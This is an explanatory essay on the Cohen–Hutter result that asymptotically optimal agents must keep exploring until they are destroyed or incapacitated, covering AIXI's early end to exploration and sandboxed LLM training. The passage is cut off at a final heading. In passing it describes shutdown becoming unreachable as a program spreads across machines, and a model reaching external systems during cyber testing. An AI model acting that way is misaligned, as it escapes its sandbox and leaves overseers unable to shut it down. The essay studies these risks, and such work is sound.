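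They also ran a computable version of AIQI on three small problems: rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, a three-card form of poker, and a 4 by 4 grid. Over eight runs of each, it earned more reward in the same computing time than an established approximation of AIXI, largely because it does no planning. The theorem doesn't cover these runs. The exploration rate started at 99.9% and decayed towards a minimum of 1%, returns had only 9 or 13 levels, and the number of predictors equaled the return horizon, while the proof needs more.

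## Why must such an agent try everything, and why does that destroy it?

Inq and BayesExp explore in different ways, but the argument that exploration destroys them relies only on their optimality guarantees. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), the two-author version of their paper with Catt, begins with a lemma that a strongly optimal agent must keep trying every behaviour in every kind of situation that keeps coming back. If one of those behaviours can be fatal, and the agent keeps getting the chance to try it, the agent will eventually die from it.

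A delivery robot follows the same path every day, past a ledge. On the path it earns a reward of 0.6 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its value is 0.6. It could also turn towards the ledge, roll up to the edge and lean out. These three steps earn nothing, and each time the robot leans out it has a 1% chance of falling. If it falls, it can't move again and its reward is 0 forever. The best policy is to stay on the path, but the robot hasn't learned that. So far it has leaned out seven times without falling or earning any reward.

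### The assumption and the lemma

A context is a set of histories. For example, "at the ledge" contains every history that ends with the robot on the path beside the ledge, and it occurs once a day. A context can also depend on the distant past, as in "the robot has leaned out at least once". The lemma applies to decidable contexts, meaning that a program can determine whether any given history belongs to the set. The behaviour to be tried, $b$, must be a computable deterministic policy. Leaning out is such a behaviour, and its length $m$ is three steps.

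The lemma also needs an assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and Hutter call the No Heaven Assumption. The agent's value must not approach the maximum:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) < 1 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

The limit superior is the highest level that the value keeps returning to, or arbitrarily close to. The robot's value never exceeds 0.6, so its world satisfies the assumption. A world can satisfy it and still give the maximal reward infinitely often. For example, if the robot received 1 and 0 on alternate steps, its value would never rise above about 0.53. The assumption fails if the agent gets longer and longer unbroken runs of maximal reward, because its value at the start of each run then approaches 1. Cohen and Hutter describe one way this could happen. If people decided to give an agent nearly maximal reward forever, and the agent could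 recognise that they had, it could stop exploring, but this would basically amount to freezing its policy.

The Try Everything Lemma can now be stated. If $\pi$ is a strongly asymptotically optimal policy and $\mu$ satisfies the No Heaven Assumption, then for every decidable context $\mathcal{C}$, every computable behaviour $b$ and every length $m$,

$$P^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big(\big|\{t : h_{<t}\in\mathcal{C}\}\big|=\infty \;\Rightarrow\; \big|\{t : h_{<t}\in\mathcal{C},\; a_{t+j}=b(h_{<t+j})\text{ for }0\le j<m\}\big|=\infty\Big)=1.$$

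Here $P^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the probability when the agent follows $\pi$ in $\mu$. If the context occurs infinitely often, then with probability 1 the agent carries out $b$ for $m$ steps from that context infinitely often. The robot must keep leaning out over the ledge for as long as it keeps passing it. If it falls on its ninth lean, it never passes the ledge again, so the lemma no longer requires it to lean.

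### The heaven environment

The proof compares the robot's world with an imaginary one that is identical until the robot leans out for the eighth time. In the imaginary world, that lean and every step after it each earn a reward of 1.

In general, the heaven environment $\nu^n_m$ copies $\mu$ until the agent has carried out $b$ for $m$ steps from $\mathcal{C}$ a total of $n$ times. The action that completes the $n$th execution earns the maximal reward, and so does every later action. A program for $\nu^n_m$ must simulate $\mu$, recognise $\mathcal{C}$, compute $b$ and count executions, so the lemma requires $\mathcal{C}$ to be decidable and $b$ to be computable. Since $\nu^n_m$ is computable, it belongs to the class $\mathcal{M}$, and a strongly optimal agent must become optimal in it too.

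Let $\mathcal{C}^n_m$ be the set of histories in which one more step would complete the $n$th execution of $b$. The robot is in $\mathcal{C}^8_3$ when it has leaned out seven times, has just turned and rolled up to the edge again, and only has to lean. I'll call this position the brink.

At the brink, the best attainable value in $\nu^n_m$ is 1, because a single action leads to maximal reward forever. The first half of the proof shows that, with probability 1, the agent is at any given brink only finitely often.

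Suppose instead that, with positive probability, the robot reaches the brink of its eighth lean infinitely often. It must then back away every time, because once it leaned out, it could never reach that brink again. As long as it backs away, it receives the same observations and rewards with the same probabilities in the real world and the heaven environment. It therefore acts the same way in both, so it also has a positive probability of backing away forever in the heaven environment.

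Cohen and Hutter conclude directly that the robot's value must be the same in both worlds, but this takes one more step. The robot chooses at random, so its value in the heaven environment includes the chance that it will still lean out. If that chance kept returning to 1%, say, the robot would eventually lean out. By Lévy's zero–one law, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that it ever leans out again goes to zero along almost every history in which it never does. Its value in the heaven environment therefore approaches its value in the real world, which is at most 0.6. The best attainable value at the brink is 1, so a gap of about 0.4 or more recurs forever, which contradicts strong optimality. In other environments the gap may be smaller, but the No Heaven Assumption keeps it from shrinking to zero.

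If the robot leans out an eighth time and finds nothing, it still has to keep trying, because there is another heaven environment in which the ninth lean is rewarded. No amount of experience rules out all such environments. Cohen and Hutter recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could be missing out on something enormous. Thinking it unlikely makes no difference under the definition of asymptotic optimality, because the agent has to become optimal in every computable environment, including those that nobody would take seriously.

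There are also hell environments, where the eighth lean leads to a reward of 0 forever, as in Plaut and colleagues' "Heaven or Hell" problem. But past disasters don't affect whether the robot is asymptotically optimal, so only the heavens it passes up matter.

### From one step to a whole behaviour

The second half of the proof is an induction on the length of the behaviour. The robot's first step is to turn towards the ledge. Suppose that, with positive probability, it passes the ledge every day but turns only $n$ times in total. After the last turn, every visit to the ledge puts it on the brink of turn number $n+1$, so it is at that brink infinitely often, which the first half of the proof ruled out. This holds for every $n$, and a countable union of events of probability zero has probability zero. So the robot turns infinitely often.

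After each turn, the robot is one action away from completing the sequence of turning and rolling up to the edge. If it completed this sequence only $n$ times, every later turn would leave it one action away from doing so an $(n+1)$th time, which leads to the same contradiction. It therefore rolls up to the edge infinitely often. Applying the argument once more shows that it also leans out infinitely often. For a behaviour of $m$ steps, we apply the argument $m$ times.

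The argument needs induction because a distant heaven may be worth less than staying on the path. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 0.9 per step on the path. A heaven that begins with the lean is two unrewarded steps away, so from the path it is worth only $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and the robot would do better to keep walking. But in another heaven environment, the rewards begin with the turn itself. That heaven is worth 1 from the path, so the robot must keep trying the turn. Once it has turned, it has the same kind of reason to roll up to the edge, and then to lean out.

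### Accessible events and the main theorem

An event is a set of infinite histories, such as all those in which the robot falls at some point. Every context has a corresponding event, "this context occurs at some point". But some events, such as "the robot never falls", don't correspond to any context, because no finite history can confirm them.

Cohen and Hutter define an event $E$ as *accessible infinitely often* in a given infinite history if there are

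- a computable deterministic policy $\pi^E$,
- a decidable context $\tau$ that occurs infinitely often,
- a number of steps $k$, and
- a probability $\varepsilon > 0$

such that following $\pi^E$ for $k$ steps from $\tau$ would cause $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$, independently each time. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible. The robot's fall is accessible infinitely often as long as it keeps passing the ledge, with $k=3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

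If a strongly asymptotically optimal agent acts in an environment that satisfies the No Heaven Assumption, then for every event $E$, with probability 1, either $E$ happens or $E$ becomes inaccessible (Theorem 1).

To prove it, suppose that $E$ stays accessible. By the lemma, the agent follows $\pi^E$ for $k$ steps from $\tau$ infinitely often. Some of these trials may overlap, so the proof counts only an infinite set of trials that don't. Each one leaves the event a chance of at most $1-\varepsilon$ of not happening, so

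$$P(E \text{ has not happened after } n \text{ trials}) \;\le\; (1-\varepsilon)^n \;\longrightarrow\; 0.$$

If each lean carries a 1% risk of falling, the robot has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 leans and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. If the risk is one in a million, its chance of survival drops to 37% after a million leans. The leans may become ever rarer, and we can't tell from the theorem when the robot will fall. But to keep passing the ledge forever without falling, it would have to survive infinitely many leans, and the probability of that is zero.

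The bound is simplest when the trial's last action decides the outcome, as when the robot leans. A trial that gives a warning is harder to handle. Suppose a crack opens in front of the robot on 1% of its visits to the edge, and the robot falls only if it then leans out anyway. Carrying out all three steps regardless of the crack still causes a fall with probability 1%. But the lemma guarantees only that the robot completes infinitely many leans, and it could complete all of them on visits without a crack, in which case the bound $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ would not apply.

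Strong optimality rules out this loophole, but showing this takes a second use of the lemma. The robot rolls up to the edge infinitely often, so it faces a crack infinitely often. "A crack has just opened" is also a decidable context, so by the lemma the robot must keep leaning out then too, and it falls the first time it does. The same step-by-step argument works for other events that the history reveals by the end of a trial, provided that a program can calculate their probabilities as the trial proceeds.

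### Agents with only the weak guarantee

A weakly optimal agent may neglect a situation that becomes rare enough. Cohen and Hutter therefore say that a context occurs *regularly* if it takes up a positive share of the agent's time in the long run:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\big[\,h_{<k}\in\mathcal{C}\,\big] > 0,$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the history is in the context and 0 if not. If the robot's day lasts 1,000 steps, it is at the ledge on one step in 1,000, which is regular. If it passed the ledge only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it would still do so infinitely often, but not regularly.

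The weak version of the lemma is the same except that the context must occur regularly. It implies Theorem 2, which states that, with probability 1, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that there is no regularly occurring context in which the agent has a fixed chance of causing it. This conclusion is weaker because the event may remain accessible infinitely often in situations that grow rarer.

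The proof carries over well to single-step behaviours. If the robot stopped turning towards the ledge, it would have a gap of about 0.4 on one step in 1,000 in some heaven environment. Its average gap would stay at about 0.0004 or more, but weak optimality requires the average to go to zero.

The published proof has a gap for longer behaviours. It shows that a weakly optimal agent can't be at a brink regularly, but then uses the stronger claim that the agent is there only finitely often. The induction also fails, because the robot may turn infinitely often but ever more rarely, and then it isn't regularly on the brink of anything that comes after the turn.

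We can recover part of the result without the induction. From the path, the heaven that begins with the next lean is worth 0.81, more than the 0.6 the robot earns by walking on, so a robot that stopped leaning out would have a gap of about 0.2 every day. For this robot, the argument covers behaviours of up to five steps. It doesn't cover the three-step lean if the robot earns 0.9 on the path, and it doesn't force a weakly optimal robot to lean out over a crack, which it may see only rarely. Theorem 2 is secure when the risk comes from a single action in a situation that occurs regularly, so a weakly optimal agent is still doomed if one careless movement could destroy it on any day of its work.

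### Any event, good or bad

Nothing in the proof depends on the event being harmful, so the theorem does not describe a tendency towards self-harm. The robot will also find the coin under the bench, press its own emergency stop and knock on every door along the path, unless those things become inaccessible first. Destruction stands out because it makes all the other events inaccessible, whereas a robot that finds the coin can still fall off the ledge the next day.

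Cohen and Hutter deliberately leave "destruction" undefined. They suggest two simple definitions for readers who want one: all future rewards are 0, or future observations and rewards no longer depend on the agent's actions. Both are open to objections. For example, if a copy of the agent is running on another machine when the original stops receiving rewards, the agent has survived according to some theories of personal identity. Because the theorem holds for every event, it covers any definition of destruction that corresponds to a set of histories.

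For sceptics who doubt that such a set exists, a footnote defines one. If you were shown the agent's history at a computer terminal and asked whether the agent seemed to have been destroyed, there is some probability, given the wiring of your neurons, that you would type "y". The set contains every infinite history in which that probability exceeds 0.9 at some point. Nobody could write this set down, but it has a formal definition, which is all the theorem requires.

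### Is the surviving agent "incapacitated"?

If the agent is never destroyed, then by Theorem 1 its destruction has become inaccessible, and Cohen and Hutter call such an agent incapacitated. In the abstract of *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that includes the three-author paper, Catt (2022) writes that an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated, "essentially it will die". This claim is stronger than the theorem, which doesn't establish whether the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated, or what incapacitation would be like.

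Suppose the ledge is the only thing that can destroy the robot, and that after each lean it survives there is a 1% chance that the town puts up a fence. The robot has about an even chance of falling before the fence goes up. If the fence comes first, the robot can never destroy itself, so it counts as incapacitated, even though it has lost only the ability to fall and still delivers its parcels exactly as before.

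An event can also become inaccessible while the agent remains able to bring it about. The definition requires a fixed probability $\varepsilon$, so an event becomes inaccessible if its probability falls toward zero. If workers strengthen the edge after every visit, so that the $n$th lean carries a risk of $1/(n+1)^2$, a robot that keeps leaning out forever has a 50% chance of never falling. If the risk falls only as $1/(n+1)$, the robot is certain to fall eventually, even though the risk of each lean drops below any fixed $\varepsilon$. The definition also requires a fixed number of steps $k$. If a program keeps adding machines and can be shut down only by sending a separate command to each one, shutdown eventually takes longer than any fixed $k$ and so becomes inaccessible, even though the program has grown more capable.

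Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that under a simple definition, destruction might become inaccessible for esoteric reasons that don't amount to real incapacitation. For example, if destruction means never receiving reward again, a benefactor who guaranteed the robot a reward of 0.01 per step would count as incapacitating it. For this reason, they don't settle on a simple definition. But a better definition wouldn't solve the problem of the fence. A human judge at a terminal would never report that the fenced-off robot had been destroyed, so destruction in the judge's sense would be inaccessible too.

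The three-author paper defends the word in a footnote, which Catt reprints. It concedes that a chess-playing agent isn't incapacitated by being unable to destroy itself, but argues that an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, would lose a huge amount of capacity if it lost all access to destruction. It notes that, as mental hospitals know, even a pen gives people the capacity to destroy themselves.

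This reply is persuasive for agents with broad abilities, because destruction is inaccessible only if every route to it is closed. If one ledge is fenced off, a delivery robot could still be destroyed by traffic, the river or its own battery. The motors that take it to its customers can also take it under a lorry, and it would be hard to remove the second ability without removing the first. Making a capable robot's destruction inaccessible by limiting its abilities would probably require severe limits.

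But the reply depends on useful abilities and dangerous ones coming together in the world. The theorem doesn't support that claim, which holds more in some cases than in others. A pen is useful and dangerous for the same reason, while a fence along a ledge removes a danger and almost nothing else. The footnote's argument also hardly applies to risks that fade because the surroundings get safer or the agent gets sturdier, since neither change requires a loss of ability. An asymptotically optimal agent that is still running after a very long time may be crippled, or it may have been lucky enough to survive until its world became safe.

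## How much does the result depend on its assumptions, and how soon does it bite?

### When near-maximal reward is attainable

The No Heaven Assumption looks like the weakest point of the theorem. Suppose the delivery robot's path gives a reward of 1 per step instead of 0.6. The robot then has a value of 1 in its own world and in every heaven environment, so it can leave the ledge alone forever and still be optimal. The proof of the lemma no longer shows that the robot must lean out.

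What counts as maximal depends on which environments the agent considers possible. If the robot's designers could assure it that no reward will ever exceed 0.6, its class would no longer include environments with higher rewards, and an ordinary day on the path would already be heaven. So the robot's trouble comes from the possibility of a higher reward than the one it gets, however large that reward is.

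In principle, a strongly optimal agent could stop exploring once it had reached heaven, but the known ones don't. Cohen and colleagues remark that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all satisfy the Try Everything Lemma whether or not heaven is accessible, so all three end up destroyed or incapacitated either way. They make this point in a parenthesis, but for Inq we can work out the reason from the way it explores.

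Inq explores to gain information, and a high reward doesn't reduce how much it has left to learn. Suppose the path gives a reward of 1, and Inq has leaned out seven times and received nothing. One of its candidate environments matches the true one except that the eighth lean gives a reward of 1/2. Walking along the path can't shift weight between these two environments, because they are identical there. If Inq kept returning to the point of leaning out an eighth time and backing away, it would therefore always expect to learn at least some fixed amount from leaning out. Its exploration probability is tied to that amount, so the probability would not approach zero. But the entropy bound shows that it must, so Inq can't keep backing away. Much the same reasoning applies to BayesExp, which also explores for information.

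Thompson sampling is harder to explain this way, because it explores only in pursuit of reward. The explanation needs candidates in which the path is very slightly worse than perfect. In one such candidate, the path gives no reward at step $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, while turning towards the ledge brings a reward of 1 forever. An endless run of rewards on the path at most halves this candidate's weight relative to the true environment's, since $(1-\tfrac14)(1-\tfrac19)(1-\tfrac1{16})\cdots = \tfrac12$. The agent therefore keeps drawing this candidate and eventually turns. If that turn gives no reward, there is another candidate in which the next turn brings a reward of 1 forever. This example covers only single actions, but it shows that even a perfect record of rewards on the path doesn't stop the agent from looking for something more reliable.

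### Settling for nearly optimal

An engineer might be happy with an agent that comes close to the optimum and stays there, as described by Kim and Lee's relaxed guarantee with tolerance $\varepsilon$. Cohen and colleagues' theorems don't cover such an agent, but their lemma extends to it. The derivation below isn't a published result.

Suppose that, with probability 1,

$$\varepsilon \;<\; 1-\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}).$$

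The right-hand side is the agent's headroom, the difference between the maximal value and the highest value that the agent keeps returning to. Suppose that, with positive probability, the agent reaches some brink infinitely often and always backs away. As in the original proof, its value in the heaven environment approaches its value in the true one. But a single action at the brink would have given it a value of 1 in the heaven environment, so its gap there eventually stays above $\varepsilon$, which contradicts the relaxed guarantee. The induction from one action to a whole behaviour uses no other fact about optimality, so it still holds. The agent must therefore still try everything, and Theorem 1 follows.

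Tolerating small errors helps only an agent that is already doing very well. The robot that earns 0.6 has a headroom of 0.4, so it must still explore dangerously with a tolerance of 0.1, or even 0.39. If the path paid 0.95, a tolerance of 0.1 would let the robot avoid that exploration, because no heaven could offer more than an extra 0.05. For the original robot to avoid it, the designers would have to accept an agent that may pass up 40% of the maximal value forever.

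Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, doesn't benefit even then. Its exploration rate never fades, so it keeps trying every short behaviour it gets the chance to try, however large its tolerance or high its reward.

The weak guarantee is much more sensitive. Suppose we allow the *average* gap to settle at up to $\varepsilon$, and consider the heaven environment in which the robot's next turn towards the ledge starts the maximal rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that never turns has a gap of 0.4 at the ledge, 0.36 one step earlier, 0.324 before that, and so on. Over a day of 1,000 steps, these gaps add up to 4, an average of 0.004. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.005, the robot can therefore meet the relaxed guarantee without ever turning towards the ledge.

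### Knowing that physics will not change tomorrow

In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, one reader objected that people don't explore like this. The reader tried new foods, met new people and thought about new ideas, but usually knew roughly what to expect. The paper's agent has to do well in every possible universe, including those in which the laws of physics change tomorrow. The reader argued that we know they won't, so we can get optimal results without such exhaustive exploration.

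Cohen replied that we are only pretty sure that they won't. More importantly, he thought that "more realistic forms of uncertainty" leave us with the same choice between forgoing knowledge, and perhaps good policies with it, and destroying ourselves. His example was slowing down some areas of science because of the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some discovery could by default devastate civilisation. That would be the safe choice, but we would lose whatever else the research might have found.

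The objection is right about the size of the class, but the proof uses only a tiny part of it. The true environment and one heaven environment for each number of leans are enough to force the robot to keep leaning. The robot can dismiss every other environment and still be doomed. If it dismisses all the heavens except those that begin with one of the first eight leans, it has to lean at most eight times, at a total risk of about 8%, and may then stop. Removing environments therefore helps if it removes the reasons for trying the dangerous thing again. The drawbacks of narrowing the class on purpose are a separate matter.

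An asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every action even if the same action in the same circumstances always has the same chances of each outcome. This assumption is a strong form of the claim that physics won't change, and it turns the problem into an ordinary bandit, where each arm pays out at a fixed but unknown rate. No finite number of pulls proves that an arm is worse, because a good arm can have a long run of bad luck. An agent with a positive chance of giving up on an arm forever would, in some other bandit, have a positive chance of giving up on the best one, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.

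Cohen and colleagues give a practical reason for proving their result in such a general setting. If the problem arose only in small, fully observable worlds, we could expect it to disappear as AI advanced, just as we might expect self-driving cars to stop crashing. They take the problem's generality as a sign that it won't go away so easily.

### How long the agent has

Theorem 1 gives no date for the agent's destruction, and none could follow from strong optimality alone, because it has no deadline either. The theorem's "with probability 1" is compatible with very long waits. Suppose AIQI controls the robot, with four available actions and an exploration rate of 1 in 1,000. On each visit to the ledge, it has about a 1 in 64 billion chance of turning, rolling up and leaning out through random moves alone. If each lean carries a 1% risk of a fall and the robot passes once a day, these moves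 would take about 18 billion years, on average, to cause a fall. The robot may fall much sooner if it leans out because it expects a reward.

To get an idea of what happens in finite time, we need to ask for more than eventual success. Bandit theory has a well-known result of this kind, which Lai and Robbins proved in 1985. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, present it for arms that pay either 0 or 1. Consider a player who does well in every such bandit, in the sense that the expected number of pulls of any worse arm grows more slowly than every positive power of the number of rounds $n$. If the better arm pays with probability $q$ and the worse one with probability $p$, then for large $n$ this player must pull the worse arm at least about

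$$\frac{\ln n}{\mathrm{kl}(p,q)} \quad\text{times, where}\quad \mathrm{kl}(p,q)=p\,\big(\ln p-\ln q\big)+(1-p)\,\big(\ln(1-p)-\ln(1-q)\big).$$

The quantity $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)$ measures how much evidence one pull gives, on average, that the arm pays at rate $p$ and not at rate $q$.

The proof resembles that of the Try Everything Lemma, but it replaces the heaven environment with a second bandit, where the arm that is worse in the real bandit is slightly better than the other. If the player pulls that arm too few times, the evidence against the second bandit stays below $\ln n$, which means the player's history is less than $n$ times as likely in the real bandit as in the second one. A player who usually stopped pulling the arm that early in the real bandit would therefore stop too early in the second one with a probability well above $1/n$. Each time, the player would pull the wrong arm nearly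 $n$ times, which is more than the assumption about the player allows.

If two arms pay with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, then $\mathrm{kl}(0.2,0.5)\approx 0.193$ and $\ln 10^6\approx 13.8$, so the player pulls the worse arm about 72 times in a million rounds. If each of those pulls carried a 1% risk of ruin, the player's chance of ruin would be about 51%.

| Rounds | Pulls of the worse arm | Chance of ruin at 1% per pull |
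|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 36 | 30% |
| One million | 72 | 51% |
| One billion | 108 | 66% |
| One trillion | 143 | 76% |

These figures are an illustration, because the theorem assumes that ruin is impossible. Its player can always go on to the next round, and loses at most 1 by pulling the wrong arm. According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), an agent can ignore risk and try all behaviours when its losses are bounded like this, because it can always make up for them later. A player who knew that an arm could be fatal would face a different problem. The theorem is also asymptotic, as *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) points out, so it doesn't strictly guarantee 72 pulls by round one million. Still, even a near-optimal strategy carries this risk. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe one called KL-UCB, whose regret comes arbitrarily close to the minimum rate.

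The table shows that many players are ruined early, but the rest take far longer. Half are ruined after a million rounds, but by the same formula it would take about $10^{38}$ rounds to ruin 99% of them. The time also depends heavily on how alike the arms are. The danger is greatest when the risky arm looks almost as good as the safe one, because the player needs so many pulls to tell them apart. If the risky arm pays with probability 0.45 instead of 0.2, the player needs about 2,760 pulls of it in a million rounds, and ruin is practically certain.

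### How present systems explore

No computable policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, so no system that runs on a computer exactly meets the theorem's central condition. The theorem could still be a good guide to a system that approximated a strongly optimal agent. Today's most capable agents are large language models that use tools and write software, and their developers train them by reinforcement learning in conditions very different from the robot's single life.

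Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training algorithm, not the trained model. The same goes for Inq. For a language model, the learner is the training process, which is outside the environments where the model acts.

Those environments are mostly disposable. *Sandman* (2026) describes production training on software tasks. For each attempt, the trainer creates a sandbox, an isolated software environment, from a stored image. The model runs commands and edits files there. The trainer then tests the model's changes in a separate sandbox made from the same image and releases both sandboxes. Every trial in the *LEGO-RL* (2026) system for coding agents also starts in a fresh sandbox.

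Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, report that a single unit of the Chinese company DeepSeek's platform serves about three million sandboxes a day. They design it on the assumption that agents may corrupt filesystems, exhaust resources or interfere with system components. An agent that wrecks its sandbox ends only that attempt, and the trainer can learn from the record. A trap inside the sandbox therefore doesn't trap the learner, so one of the theorem's essential conditions, that the learner can't restart, doesn't hold.

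The exploration is also finite and selective, so it doesn't have to try everything. In one experiment, *ClawGym* (2026) trained its agents for 100 steps, with eight tasks per step and eight attempts at each task. That makes 6,400 attempts, so a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would have less than a 1% chance of appearing. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports runs of 50 and 150 steps that excluded unlikely choices. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. At each point, these runs considered only the 20 most likely tokens, then kept only the top ones that together made up about 80% of the probability. A model sampled in this way can't take an action that requires an excluded token unless training first makes that token more likely.

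After training, a model's parameters usually stay fixed. Genewein and colleagues say the current pipeline leads to "frozen-parameter models" and list continual learning among the practical limitations of today's systems. A frozen model can still adapt to what it reads during a task, and it can still do damage by mistake. But it lacks the guarantee of asymptotic optimality that would force it to keep testing whether a dangerous action has become rewarding.

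The No Heaven Assumption may fail as well. Many training tasks give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model that always solves its task already gets the maximum reward. Other conditions of the theorem do hold, because these systems choose their actions with some randomness and irreversible mistakes are possible in the world where people eventually use them.

Sandboxes make exploration safe only if they are realistic and well isolated. In an unrealistic sandbox, the model learns about the sandbox rather than the world. The *Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models trained repeatedly against one frozen simulator earned rising rewards while their performance on held-out tests declined. Researchers responded by varying the simulated responses or training several simulators together. This reduces the problem, but a simulator can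 reflect only what its designers knew or what was in the data behind it, so someone has to explore the real world to learn anything else.

If a sandbox isn't well isolated, a restart doesn't undo everything the agent did. In August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI tightened its sandboxing and network access after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Plaut and colleagues had already warned that the assumptions of reversibility and periodic resets may not always hold in high-stakes applications. Cohen and colleagues compare the assumption that mistakes are reversible with the common assumption that noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve). Algorithms built for Gaussian noise often do only slightly worse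 on real noise, but those built for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in the real one because they don't account for catastrophes.

A system that kept updating itself from its own experience in the world, with no copy to restore and no end to its training, would be much more like the delivery robot. Even if it weren't asymptotically optimal, it would eventually be destroyed if it always kept some fixed chance of taking each available action and repeatedly faced situations where a short sequence of actions had at least a fixed probability of destroying it.

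## Why does a Bayes-optimal agent stop exploring, and is that safer?

An agent could avoid this outcome by giving up a dangerous action once it has good reason to think the action won't benefit it. AIXI, Hutter's idealised Bayes-optimal agent, can do this because it doesn't have to become optimal in every computable environment. It tries something new only if it expects to benefit.

### How AIXI decides what to try

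After the history $h_{<t}$, AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected value under its current beliefs:

$$\pi^{*}_{\xi} \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}).$$

The same policy $\pi$ appears in every term because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it can't choose a separate policy for each. But if an action would reveal which of two environments is the true one, the policy can continue differently after each result, and the sum includes the extra reward this brings. AIXI therefore needs no separate rule for exploring, such as Inq's expeditions. It explores whenever the reward it expects to gain from exploring is greater than the reward it expects to give up.

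Whether a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring, and whether that is safer, depends on its prior. AIXI usually gives an environment $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$, so each extra bit halves the weight. That length depends on the programming language or, formally, on the universal Turing machine. AIXI is therefore a family of agents, one for each choice of machine.

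Lattimore and Hutter note that people usually assume Bayesian agents balance exploring and exploiting in a principled way. In 2004 Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by proving that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is even weakly asymptotically optimal in that class. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) still write, in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment with a positive prior probability, which Orseau's theorem rules out.

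### The "good enough" effect

Leike gives a short proof of the theorem, which he takes from Orseau's *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). In the environment $\mu$, the agent can stay where it is, for a reward of 1/2 per step, or take a detour that gives no reward and returns it to where it started. A detour that starts at step $t$ lasts long enough to use up all but a fraction $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight, so later detours are longer. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a detour takes 44 steps if it starts at step 100 and 132 steps if it starts at step one million.

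Suppose a Bayes-optimal agent took the detour infinitely often. The true value of its policy each time it set out would be at most $1/t$, which goes to zero. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, so the value it expected when setting out would also go to zero.

But the agent could have stayed, which is worth 1/2 in $\mu$. Because $\mu$ is deterministic, its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight $w(\mu)$ when $\mu$ is the true environment, so staying always has an expected value of at least $w(\mu)/2$. An agent that maximises expected value can't keep choosing a plan whose expected value goes to zero when it could stay instead, so after some step $t_0$ it never takes the detour again.

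Another environment could be identical to $\mu$ up to step $t_0$ but give a reward of 1 forever if the agent sets out at any later step. The agent has the same history in both environments, so it stays and collects 1/2. Its value is 1/2 below the optimum at every step from then on, so it fails the strong guarantee, the weak guarantee and optimality in mean.

Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect. The agent concludes that its current strategy is good enough and that further exploration isn't worth the reward it would give up. We can't tell from the proof how soon this happens. If $w(\mu)$ is tiny, the agent may take many detours before it stops exploring.

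### One failure at step 100

Cohen and colleagues give an example in which we can calculate when exploration stops paying. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives nothing before some step $i$ and a reward of 1 from step $i$ onwards. The agent doesn't know $i$, and there may be no such step. Its prior gives probability 1/2 to "never" and probability

$$\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$$

to each starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, which is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, 1/24 for step 2, and so on. The discount factor is 0.9.

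If the agent never tries action 1, its value is 0.5. Suppose it tries action 1 once, at step 0. With probability 1/4 it receives a reward of 1 and can go on receiving it forever, for a value of 1. With probability 3/4 it gets nothing on that step and goes back to action 0, for a value of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. The expected value of this plan is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875,$$

so a Bayes-optimal agent has to explore early in its life.

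Now suppose that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, which rules out every starting step up to 100. The prior gave all the later ones together a probability of only 1/204, compared with 1/2 for "never". The posterior probability of "never" is therefore

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/204} = \frac{102}{103}.$$

Waiting doesn't change this, because action 0 gives the same reward in every case. If the agent tries action 1 again at some later step, its value is at most 0.45 if the answer is "never", and it can't be more than 1 otherwise. The expected value of trying again is thus at most

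$$\frac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455.$$

Action 0 gives 0.5, so the agent never tries action 1 again. By the same calculation, a failure at step 9 would already have been enough to make it stop trying action 1.

Stopping maximises the agent's expected reward, but there is still about a 1% chance that action 1 will start giving reward at some later step, say step 150. If it does, the agent will never find out and will receive half the available reward from then on.

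### The robot at the ledge

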